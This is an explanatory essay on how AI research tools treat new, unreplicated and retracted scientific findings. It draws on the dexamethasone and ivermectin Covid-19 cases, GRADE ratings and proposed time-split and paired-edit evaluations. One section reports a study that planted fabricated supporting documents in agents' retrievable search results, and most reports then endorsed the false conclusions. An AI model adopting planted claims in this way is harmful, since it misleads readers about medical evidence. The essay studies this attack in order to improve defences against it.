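In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) reversed the findings in every abstract they gave to seven models. The models' conclusions scored about 2.5 to 3.2 out of 5 with the true abstracts and around 1 with the reversed ones. Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier and supplied only evidence that supported the wrong conclusion. A model meant to summarise the studies it receives has some reason to follow them, although a human reviewer would surely question a trial of mustard gas.

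Agents that run their own searches can find evidence against a false claim, but they often adopt the claim anyway. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, along with documents that supported it. They added these documents to the results that two open-source agent systems could retrieve, and ran each system with three models. On average, 55% of reports endorsed the false conclusion when there was a planted document, compared with none when there wasn't.

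Adding more documents barely changed the rate, which was 61% with three and 58% with five, so the agents hardly distinguished between claims with one source and claims with several. A tool that did the same would treat an unreplicated finding much like a replicated one.

The agents were most likely to adopt a false conclusion from a document that looked like a research paper (61%) and least likely from a social media post (38%). Timing had a larger effect. The agents adopted the conclusion in 41% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, and in 86% when they arrived just before the final report, which left little chance to find contrary evidence. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

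The models could recognise the documents as misleading when asked to check them. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, had all classified as misleading. A prompt to verify important claims lowered the adoption rate in one of the agent systems from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%.

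These checks would be less useful for a genuine study that nobody has repeated. A search can expose an invented institution or a made-up result, but the only evidence it will find against last month's back-pain trial is the old review. The tool would still have to judge the trial by its size and design.

### Retracted papers

A retraction is much easier to verify than a weak design, but models rarely identify one from their training alone. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide public attention. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B classified 82% as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%.

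When the models did recognise a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

Thelwall also tested 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, and the models rarely called them retracted. With the full text, they made this error in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.1%. Nearly half of the answers in that test were missing or in an unusable format. With only titles and abstracts, the error rate was about 0.06%.

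Even with a false-alarm rate this low, most of a tool's warnings can be wrong when few papers are retracted. Suppose a tool finds 10,000 papers, 20 of which have been retracted. A model that catches 15% of retractions, the average in this test, would flag three of them and miss 17. At a false-alarm rate of 0.06%, it would also flag about six papers that had not been retracted, so two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

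AI tools could avoid most of this by checking online whether each paper they cite has been retracted. Retractions are publicly recorded in sources such as the Retraction Watch database and Crossref, which holds data on published papers. Such a check would not depend on the model's memory and would show, for instance, that the 2023 paper on highly replicable findings had been retracted. Thelwall notes that the web versions of chatbots can search for retractions but did not test whether they do.

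Failed replications are harder to look up than retractions because they are usually published as separate papers, with no notice added to the original. A tool has to find the later study and recognise that it tested the same claim.

Asking a model to find flaws cannot replace these checks. When Thelwall asked the models whether full articles contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS flagged 58% to 95%. A manual check found that some of the flagged errors were not errors, some were trivial and a few were plausible. If a tool attached a warning to nearly every paper, readers would learn to ignore it.

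### Caveats that disappear in the summary

Even if a tool judges a study correctly, its summary can make the finding sound more general than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for claims about whole groups that didn't say how many people they applied to, results stated in the present tense, and recommendations to act. For example, "patients who took the extract reported less pain" might become "the extract reduces back pain".

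Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise them, 65 of its summaries contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Claude models broadened claims much less, and in some tests their summaries made broad claims no more often than the original texts did. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles.

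Some broad claims may be justified, since a well-tested result can deserve the present tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence supported each one. The models they tested also date from March 2025 or earlier. But the past tense and the number of patients help readers see that a finding comes from one small trial. If a summary drops them, readers cannot easily discount the finding themselves.

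### When medical advice changes

The opposite failure is to repeat a conclusion after the evidence has overturned it. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions on which Cochrane reviews had changed their verdict. The models answered from memory, choosing between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

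Vladika and colleagues attribute this to outdated knowledge, and they found models citing reviews more than a decade old. However, random guessing among three verdicts would also produce the outdated one a third of the time. The models may have had little information about many of these questions, in which case the percentages are only weak evidence that they favor old conclusions.

Models rarely repeat outdated advice when they are shown the newer evidence. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models old clinical recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines. Across 1,709 changes, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised the change 98% of the time and gave clinically correct advice 92% of the time, but included every part of the change only 78% of the time. The much smaller Qwen3-4B included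 every part only 59% of the time, but kept outdated content in just 6% of its answers.

The more common fault was leaving something out, such as which patients the new advice applies to. Two clinicians examined 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found that 144 left out part of the change in advice, and that 61 of those were clinically wrong.

Outdated content was especially likely to remain when a guideline changed how strongly or confidently it recommended something. Qwen3-4B retained it in 11% of these cases, compared with 3% when the guideline added a new recommendation. A replication often brings this kind of change, because the claim stays the same but deserves more or less confidence.

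### Which error is more likely?

AI tools that search before answering probably accept weak new results more often than they repeat old conclusions that newer evidence has overturned. In these tests, models usually followed the document they were given, so they answered well when it was an updated guideline and badly when it was a planted falsehood. A tool is more likely to repeat an old conclusion when its search misses the newer evidence, because the model then has only older papers and what it learned in training to rely on.

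The tests cannot show how well models choose between old and new evidence, because the same response is correct throughout each one. The new document was always right in the guideline test and always wrong in the planted-document test. A model that believed every new document would do well on the first test and badly on the second without judging any of them. Neither test includes a genuine new trial whose findings might be right or wrong.

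An instruction to favour or distrust new evidence could therefore fix one error and worsen the other. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to give priority to the updated guideline, the share of its answers that were clinically correct rose from 80% to 83%. The same instruction would make a tool more likely to report the back-pain trial's 15-point benefit without discounting it.

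## What should a research tool tell its reader about a new finding?

A research tool should tell its reader how large the effect probably is, how certain the evidence is, and why, and leave the decision to the reader. The certainty ratings the World Health Organization (WHO) used for two well-known Covid-19 drugs gave the right indication both times. A rule based on a finding's age, or on whether it had been replicated, would have misjudged at least one of them.

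### When is a finding good enough to act on?

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, B the gain from acting on it if it is true, and C the loss from acting on it if it is false. On average, acting gains *p*B and loses (1 − *p*)C, so it beats doing nothing when

*p* > C / (B + C)

Suppose a person with back pain values relief at three times the price and bother of taking the extract, so B = 3 and C = 1. The threshold is then 25%, and a claim with a 40% probability passes it. If the same person had to give up a treatment that already helps, C might be 6. That would raise the threshold to 67%, and the 40% claim would fall short. A tool that printed only "promising" or "unproven" would give the same answer in both cases.

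The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a person can often wait. Suppose the results of a replication with 90% power are due soon. Someone who acts only if it succeeds can expect to gain 0.4 × 0.9 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 1, or 1.05, compared with 0.6 for acting at once. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay removes more than about 43% of the 1.05. That favours waiting before surgery, which nobody can undo. It matters much less for a supplement, because the person can start today and stop if the replication fails.

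A researcher choosing what to test next may want an uncertain finding at the top of the answer, while a doctor might want it below the established treatments. If a claim has a 40% chance of being true, a good replication would move that to about 92% if it succeeded or 7% if it failed. A claim already at 98% would hardly move.

### Who should weigh the costs of error?

Philosophers disagree about whether scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when they decide what to accept. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that they have to. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought people should demand stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

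Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report probabilities and let other people apply their own thresholds. Rudner had anticipated this answer and objected that stating a probability means accepting that the probability has that value.

In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to decide which borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. A lenient standard risks false alarms and a strict one risks missing a real danger, but readers can't tell from the final probability which standard was used. Critics such as Gregor Betz reply that scientists can hedge their statements until nobody could reasonably dispute them.

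A research tool can mostly follow Jeffrey's advice, since it rarely knows whether its reader is a patient, a regulator or a student. But Douglas's point applies to it too. Counting the concentrated extract as a separate treatment raises the estimated benefit from about 2 points to 6 or 7. Readers can't learn that from a hedge in the final sentence, so the tool should state such choices openly.

### Dexamethasone: one large trial that proved right

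Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that dampens the immune system. In early 2020 doctors did not know whether it would help or harm people with Covid-19. Many guidelines advised against steroids, while Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases, and in some groups of patients as many as half received them (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021).

RECOVERY, a British trial, randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients to dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. The table shows the share of patients who died within 28 days, according to the final report by Horby and colleagues. A rate ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug.

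| Breathing support at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

The independent committee that monitored the data saw a benefit as early as 28 May 2020. According to *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*, it also saw what looked like significant harm in patients who did not need oxygen, so it waited for complete follow-up before any announcement. In the final data, that harm was no longer statistically significant.

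The investigators announced the result on 16 June in the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). They estimated that the drug would prevent one death for every eight or so ventilated patients treated. The announcement probably contained a mistake that a careful tool could have caught. For ventilated patients, it gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.88 and a p-value of 0.0003, but a 95% interval that wide implies a p-value of about 0.005. The numbers fit if the interval was a 99% one.

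There was surprisingly little independent confirmation. *20% reduction in deaths reported in meta-analysis of 7 randomized trials*, in Physician's Weekly, reports that three other steroid trials stopped early after the announcement. The WHO steroid guideline described in *A living WHO guideline on drugs* (Lamontagne, Agoritsas and colleagues) drew on seven trials with 1,703 critically ill patients, but about 1,000 of those patients came from RECOVERY. Subtracting them from the pooled totals leaves six trials in which roughly 36% of patients on steroids died, compared with 42% on usual care. That difference is in the same direction as RECOVERY's, but chance could easily explain it.

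The result has nevertheless lasted, and *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* treats the benefit of low doses for patients short of oxygen as established. It also notes the earlier finding that higher doses harmed some patients who were on oxygen but not on a ventilator. A tool that left out the dose could therefore give dangerous advice.

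### Ivermectin: many favourable studies that proved wrong

In November 2020 a team led by Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, a drug used against parasites, reduced deaths from Covid-19. Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington (2022), in *Ivermectin for COVID-19*, give the study's risk ratio as 0.08, which means a 92% lower risk of death.

Meta-analyses soon included the preprint. In early 2021 Andrew Hill, a respected researcher on HIV drugs, presented a pooled risk ratio of 0.17, or 83% fewer deaths. Paul Sax, the journal editor who later published the analysis, writes in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that the researchers behind the largest trial had repeatedly assured Hill that their data were sound. By the time Hill's analysis appeared on 6 July 2021, further trials had reduced the estimate to 56% fewer deaths, still highly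 significant.

Eight days later the preprint server withdrew Elgazzar's study. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, had been among the first to find signs of plagiarism and fabricated data, according to CodeBlue's *Huge Study Claiming Ivermectin Effective Against Covid-19 Retracted Amid Fraud, Plagiarism Concerns* (2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin* reports that investigators found patients in the raw data who had apparently died before the trial began, and others in groups of four that looked like copies of the same four people.

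Hill offered to retract the meta-analysis and repeated it with the trials sorted by quality. In the trials at low risk of bias, the risk ratio was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.66). The benefit had depended largely on poor studies. A later review of phase III trials, *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, also found no significant effect.

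The threshold for action does not by itself explain why doctors should have held back. Ivermectin was cheap and fairly safe, and a drug that prevented most deaths would have been very valuable. If B is 20 times C, the threshold is under 5%, and early in 2021 a reasonable reader might have put the probability above that. The editorial that accompanied Hill's paper included the question "Too Good to Pass Up or Too Good to Be True?" in its title.

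There are two answers to this argument. First, C includes whatever people give up because they trust the drug, such as a vaccine or a place in a trial of something better. Second, when the gain is that large, the decision depends on whether the probability is 3% or 10%, and bad data do the most damage in that range. WHO (2021) noted that there was no persuasive evidence of how ivermectin could work against Covid-19, which is a reason to start with a low prior. Its panel judged that most well-informed patients would be reluctant to take a drug whose effects were so uncertain.

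### Five rules a tool could follow

The table shows what a tool would have reported under each of five rules on the day of the RECOVERY announcement and when Hill first presented the ivermectin results. It assumes the tool had the data each rule needs.

| Rule | Data it needs | Dexamethasone, June 2020 | Ivermectin, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude unreplicated work | A record of replications | Nothing about the trial | A large benefit, since several trials agree |
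| Reduce weight by age | Publication dates | The trial, below older guidelines against steroids | A benefit, with a discount that fades each month |
| Label replication status | A record of replications and retractions | "One trial, not yet repeated" | "Several trials agree" |
| Shrink the estimate | Effect, standard error and the usual spread of effects | 16% fewer deaths instead of 17% | 32% fewer deaths instead of 83% |
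| Rate certainty (GRADE) | The design, conduct and results of every relevant trial | Probably moderate certainty | Very low certainty |

Excluding unreplicated work would have led to more deaths from Covid-19. WHO published its steroid guideline on 2 September, 11 weeks after RECOVERY's announcement, and a tool that excluded the finding until then would have left it out all summer, while many patients were dying. Lamontagne and colleagues estimate that steroids prevent 67 deaths for every 1,000 patients with severe Covid-19 and 87 for every 1,000 who are critically ill. A tool that required the other trials to reach significance without RECOVERY would have excluded the finding for even longer. Ivermectin would have met the same requirement, because several weak trials supported it.

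A rule that discounts findings more the newer they are would have treated RECOVERY and the Elgazzar preprint identically in the week each appeared. By July 2021, the preprint was eight months old, and the rule would have restored much of its weight. It would have most heavily discounted the newest document on the subject, which was the notice withdrawing the preprint. The rule's only real advantage is that dates are easy to obtain.

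Labeling a finding "not yet repeated" does less harm than discounting it, because the reader still sees the finding. But the same label applies to both a trial of 6,425 patients and a fabricated preprint. It becomes useful when it also gives the number of independent teams, the number of patients and whether outsiders have seen the data.

Shrinkage, which pulls imprecise estimates towards typical values, distinguishes the two drugs. The figures in the table are calculated by assuming that the logarithms of true risk ratios scatter around zero with a spread of 0.2, so about two-thirds of treatments change the death rate by less than roughly a fifth. Under this assumption, the ivermectin preprint's 92% reduction in deaths shrinks to 16%, the same as dexamethasone's shrunken estimate. But the range of likely effects is much wider for ivermectin, from 43% fewer deaths to 22% more, than for dexamethasone,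 from 24% fewer to 7% fewer. A tool that printed only the central estimate would make the two drugs look equally good.

Once Hill pooled the preprint with other trials, shrinkage no longer protected the reader. The pooled 83% reduction in deaths shrinks to 32%, with a range of 4% to 52%, which still excludes zero effect. Shrinkage corrects for chance, and fabricated patients make a result look less like chance, just as real ones do. *Exploring some questions about meta-analysis (using ivermectin as an example)* (2022) makes the same point about a pooled analysis of 29 ivermectin studies, that data with huge unknown biases are of little use and should be thrown out first.

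### How GRADE handled both drugs

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), the system that WHO and many other guideline writers use, rates the certainty of evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, disagreement between studies, a poor match between the studies and the question, imprecision, or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it, mostly for observational studies, if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. Neither a study's age nor the lack of a replication is in itself a reason to change the rating.

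In September 2020 WHO's panel rated the evidence that steroids prevent deaths as moderate certainty. For patients with severe but not critical illness, that rating was based on one large, well-run trial, RECOVERY, which Lamontagne and colleagues note supplied all the usable data on deaths.

The panel then decided separately what to recommend, considering harms, costs and what patients would want, much as in the threshold rule. It made a strong recommendation because it believed that almost all fully informed patients would choose the treatment. The panel did not reach consensus on this and had to vote, with 80% support required for a strong recommendation. The experts disagreed about what to do even though they had the same evidence, which is a good reason for a tool to report certainty separately from advice.

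In March 2021, WHO reviewed 16 trials of ivermectin with 2,407 participants. It rated the evidence on deaths as very low certainty, because of the risk of bias and the small number of deaths, and advised using the drug only in trials. The panel could see that the evidence was poor without detecting the fraud in the Elgazzar preprint, which the server withdrew more than three months later.

Two drugs are a small test of GRADE, and it might do worse on others. It also depends on judgement, and trained reviewers can disagree. WHO aimed to publish a guideline within a month of the trials that prompted it, while a research tool has minutes and would have to rely on a language model. In the tests described earlier, models could rate a study's evidence much as experts do but often failed to adjust their conclusions to match. GRADE's four levels are also not probabilities, so checking their calibration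 would first require deciding what "moderate" should mean in numbers.

Readers can also take the estimate and ignore its certainty rating. In April 2021 a website claimed that WHO's own data showed ivermectin cutting deaths by 81%, and asked why WHO would not recommend it. Science Feedback's *The World Health Organization doesn't recommend ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment* explains that the apparent benefit came from small, weakly designed studies. A tool should therefore put the estimate and its certainty in the same sentence, so that it is harder to quote one without the other.

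The best combination is probably a GRADE-style rating with a shrunken estimate and its range. The tool should then list replication status among the reasons for the rating. If it has already lowered the estimate for imprecision, it should say so, or the reader may discount the estimate twice.

### Looking up a finding's record

To explain its rating, a tool needs a record of what has happened to a finding since publication. For replications, the Center for Open Science provides a searchable registry of SCORE's outputs and open data, and FORRT maintains a database of replications, mainly in psychology and neighbouring fields. These records cover very little of the literature, and even SCORE completed replications for only about 4% of the papers it sampled. For most papers, a tool can only report "no replication found", which doesn't mean that nobody has replicated the finding.

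Retraction records are more complete, but people do not always check them. In August 2021, Cruciani and colleagues submitted a review that appeared to favour ivermectin and still included the Elgazzar trial, which had been withdrawn weeks earlier. They explain in a *Correction* that they had not known about the withdrawal. They had at least rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. A search for the word "retracted" might also have missed the problem. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, the server later changed the notice to an expression of concern, pending a formal investigation.

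A tool also has to check the studies inside each review it cites. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reports that Hill's journal issued its expression of concern on 9 August, almost four weeks after the preprint was withdrawn, and that the meta-analysis did not yet link to the notice. During those weeks the meta-analysis would have passed an ordinary retraction check, but a tool that also checked the included trials could have found the problem on 14 July.

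Citations are another source of evidence, if a tool can tell support from criticism. Services such as scite label citing sentences as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, built a more detailed network from 127 papers on computer vision. For each pair of papers, a language model read every paragraph in which one discussed the other and labelled the relation as critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral. It also recorded whether the tone was positive or negative. This produced 8,260 labelled claims, and the labels agreed closely with a human check of 150 of them.

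That agreement shows that the model interpreted the citing authors correctly, but not that they were right about the paper they cited. In early 2021 such a network would have recorded widespread adoption of the Elgazzar preprint, because many reviews used its data. It would contain almost nothing about a finding from last month.

Those reviews also illustrate how one study can look like many. The preprint was among the largest trials in a favourable review led by the physician Pierre Kory, and it appeared in Hill's and Cruciani's reviews as well. A tool that counted three reviews as three confirmations would have counted the same patients three times. Reviewers can measure overlap with the corrected covered area,

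(*N* − *r*) / (*rc* − *r*)

where *c* is the number of reviews, *r* the number of different trials and *N* the total number of entries across the reviews. It is 0 if no trial appears twice and 1 if every review contains every trial. Suppose three reviews have ten trials each and share eight of them. Then *N* is 30 and *r* is 14, so the overlap is 16/28, or 57%, and the reader has 14 trials' worth of evidence instead of 30.

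A tool that has the list of trials can also leave out one trial at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds. It should do this itself where it can. Kory's team said that removing the withdrawn study left their results largely unchanged, but *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* found that they had also added three new studies without declaring it.

### Rerunning the original analysis

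For papers with open data, a tool could also rerun the analysis. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tested this on 180 studies from SCORE, following a plan they registered in June 2026. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 each paper, a short statement of its claim and a dataset. The model had to write and run its own code and was told not to copy the published statistics. It analysed every study five times, and each run cost no more than $5.

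The model obtained a usable estimate for 169 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of them, but its estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 24%, and within 0.20 in half. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 did about as well or slightly better.

In the 82 studies that human analysts had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. The model was not necessarily more accurate, because the humans were free to choose other defensible methods. Its estimates correlated moderately with the published effects (0.46) and hardly at all with the humans' estimates (0.11), so it may have stayed closer to the paper. But giving it only the abstract made little difference, which suggests that it was not simply following the published methods.

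The 80% also combines two kinds of check. Where the original data were unavailable, Holtdirk and colleagues used data from a replication, and the model recovered the original effect less often. The results in those cases depend partly on whether the effect appeared in new people, so they are not pure reproductions.

Holtdirk and colleagues stress that even a perfect reproduction cannot replace a replication, because it involves no new data. Fabricated data can also reproduce perfectly. Inspecting the raw data for duplicates and impossible dates exposed the Elgazzar preprint, and a tool with access to the data could run the same checks. After a successful rerun, the tool can tell the reader that the published number follows from the data, but not whether the effect will appear in other people.

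### What current tools disclose

Some tools give readers a summary that can be mistaken for a measure of evidence. Consensus shows a coloured meter of how many papers answer a question with "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* describes a September 2025 test of the tool. When asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, Consensus answered that there was not enough evidence in humans, but its meter showed most papers pointing towards yes. The meter counted weak and strong studies equally, and the quick mode used in most of the test read only the abstracts of at most ten papers.

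The wording of Consensus's answers also varied when the tester asked it the same question about acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy three times. Only one answer explained that a mother's fever or illness, rather than the drug, might account for the risk to the child. On low birth weight, one answer cited "some studies" that found no increased risk, while another cited "large studies and systematic reviews". A reader would reasonably take those as different levels of certainty, though the literature had not changed between runs.

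Seven other tools answered the same question in the test. Elicit, Gemini and ChatGPT mentioned the alternative explanation, but SciSpace, OpenEvidence, Copilot and Claude did not. The test is more than a year old and these products change quickly, so it is a poor guide to which is best today. But it does show why a tool should follow a fixed rule for expressing certainty, since some readers will not see the caveat if it depends on how the model happens to phrase a sentence.

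### A model answer

For the invented back-pain trial, a good answer would give the published result next to the tool's own estimate and say what the tool has corrected for. It would give reasons for its rating that a reader can check, and leave out the trial's publication date as a reason for doubt. It would also mention what the trial could not show about harm, since readers need that to judge C. If a side effect strikes one person in 100, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 patients on the extract would have had it. The answer might read:

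> In a new trial of 60 people with chronic back pain, those who took a concentrated form of the extract scored 15 points lower on a 100-point pain scale than those who took a placebo. The certainty of this evidence is low because the trial was small, a search found no other trial of the concentrated form, and eight older trials of the ordinary extract found little or no benefit. After a correction for the trial's small size, the likely benefit is about 6 points, but the true effect could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 13 points better. Only 30 people took the extract, so the trial could easily have missed uncommon side effects.

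## How can a tool's treatment of new findings be tested?

Developers can test how a tool treats new findings in three ways. They can limit the tool to literature published by a chosen date and score its forecasts against what later studies find. They can change one fact about a study, such as its date, and measure how much the tool's answer changes. They can also build a test set on which a tool can't score well by trusting every new finding or by doubting every one. Current benchmarks cover parts of this, but none of those described below combines all three tests or measures what readers conclude.

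### Why correct citations are not enough

Most checks of research tools test whether each cited source supports its sentence. Suppose a tool answers the back-pain question by saying that patients on the concentrated extract scored 15 points lower than those on a placebo, that none had serious side effects, and that the researchers call the extract promising. If the trial report supports all three sentences, the answer gets a perfect score. But it leaves out the eight older trials and the small size of the new one, so readers will expect far too large a benefit. *DeepFact* (2026) lists this error as "cherry-picked synthesis" (selecting evidence that supports a claim and omitting stronger evidence against it).

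Many tools fail even the simpler check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives citation accuracies of 78% to 94% on one benchmark, and *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites another evaluation that found 40% to 80%. The 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) consistently linked to relevant, working pages, but their claims became less accurate when they searched more deeply, even though the links looked as good as before.

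### A time-split test

A time-split test asks the tool to forecast results that nobody knew when the evidence was collected. It has five steps.

1. Save a copy of the literature on a chosen date.
2. List findings that are new and unreplicated on that date and that another team plans to test.
3. Give the tool only the saved copy. Ask for the probability that each later study will succeed by a stated measure, the size of effect it will find, and a range with an 80% chance of containing that effect.
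4. When the later studies report, calculate the Brier score for the probabilities, the average error of the effect sizes, and how often the ranges contained the result.
5. Compare the tool with simple rules, such as giving every claim its field's base rate or halving every published effect.

In a similar test, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used the registered research plans for 36 papers to create 1,459 questions about effect sizes. The papers' results first appeared in 2026. Six models answered without internet access, and each was asked only about papers released after its training data ended. The newest, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the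 time did so 75% to 83% of the time.

Those models had no earlier result to discount. To test a research tool, evaluators would also give it the original study and ask it to predict what the next one will find. If a larger trial of the back-pain extract found a benefit of 5 points, a tool that had forecast 6 would be off by 1 point, and one that had repeated the published 15 would be off by 10.

Evaluators also need to take forecasts of a given size and check the average result, because starting from the results can make a tool that shrinks its estimates correctly look too cautious. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning systems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation, but when the actual change was 2 standard deviations,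 it typically predicted only about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. However, even an ideal forecaster with imperfect information would appear to do this, because the largest results partly reflect things it could not foresee. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, by a rough calculation from the published figures, so its forecasts were slightly too large.

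Replications can take years. The SCORE programme, for example, retested claims that were at least seven years old. Drug trials are a faster source of retests, because companies register phase III trials in advance and many of these trials retest a phase II result.

### Keeping the outcome out of the test

A date filter on a search engine does not reliably hide later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's filter to search for pages from before each of 393 forecasting questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. Some publishers had updated old pages, and others showed recent headlines beside old articles. On 93 questions with leaks, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 when it read only pages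 without leaks and 0.11 when it read pages with strong leaks. In *OracleProto* (2026), the choice of filtering method changed scores by more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of 27 configurations. Using a saved copy of the literature avoids most of these leaks.

The data given to a tool can also reveal the outcome. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested whether four models could tell which of 675 cancer trials had run to completion. When a trial ends, the registry replaces its planned number of patients with the actual number, which is usually low if the trial stopped early. The ratio of the two numbers separated completed trials from stopped ones better than a statistical model that used all the registry fields. The registry keeps every earlier version of a record, so evaluators can give a tool the version from before the outcome.

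Models may also have memorised outcomes. Given only a trial's design, the four models produced its exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Without enrolment figures, their AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.72 to 0.90 on the older trials, but 0.57 to 0.72 on 136 trials whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because Claude Opus 5.5, which has more recent training data than GPT-5.5, had almost no lead on the trials that only it could have seen.

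The SCORE outcomes became public in April 2026, so they may be in the training data of later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose data run to June 2026. Holtdirk and colleagues tested whether a model had memorised the original papers by giving it each paper's reference and claim, without the data, and asking for the effect size. They flagged answers within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. Evaluators could ask about replication results in the same way, although some close answers would be good predictions or lucky guesses.

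Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff is not a reliable check. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs. Four still did better on the older questions, because models know more about events close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one that could not have seen any of the outcomes.

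Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the test result. Suppose a claim failed to replicate, and a tool with no memory of this would have given it a 50% chance of replicating, for a squared error of 0.25. If a faint memory lowers the forecast to 25%, the error falls to 0.0625. Perfect memory would reduce the error to zero, so the faint memory provides three-quarters of that improvement.

### Paired edits

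A tool could forecast well overall and still penalise studies for being recent. To check for this, evaluators can give it two versions of a study that differ in one respect and compare its answers.

In the first pair, the back-pain trial is dated 2016 in one version and 2026 in the other, and nothing else changes. Because the evidence is the same, the tool's probability, effect size and wording should hardly change, provided the right answer does not depend on the date. The right answer does depend on the date when the question is what guidelines recommended in a given year. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) changed the year in such questions and found that models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on past guidance as on current guidance.

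In the second pair, only the replication status changes. In one version, nobody has repeated the trial. In the other, a second team repeated it with 90% power and found the effect again. By the earlier calculation, the probability should rise from 40% to 92%, which multiplies the odds by 18. A tool that jumped to 98% would overreact, multiplying the odds by about 74, while one that rose only to 75% would underreact, multiplying them by 4.5. If the second team instead failed to find the effect, the probability should fall to about 7%.

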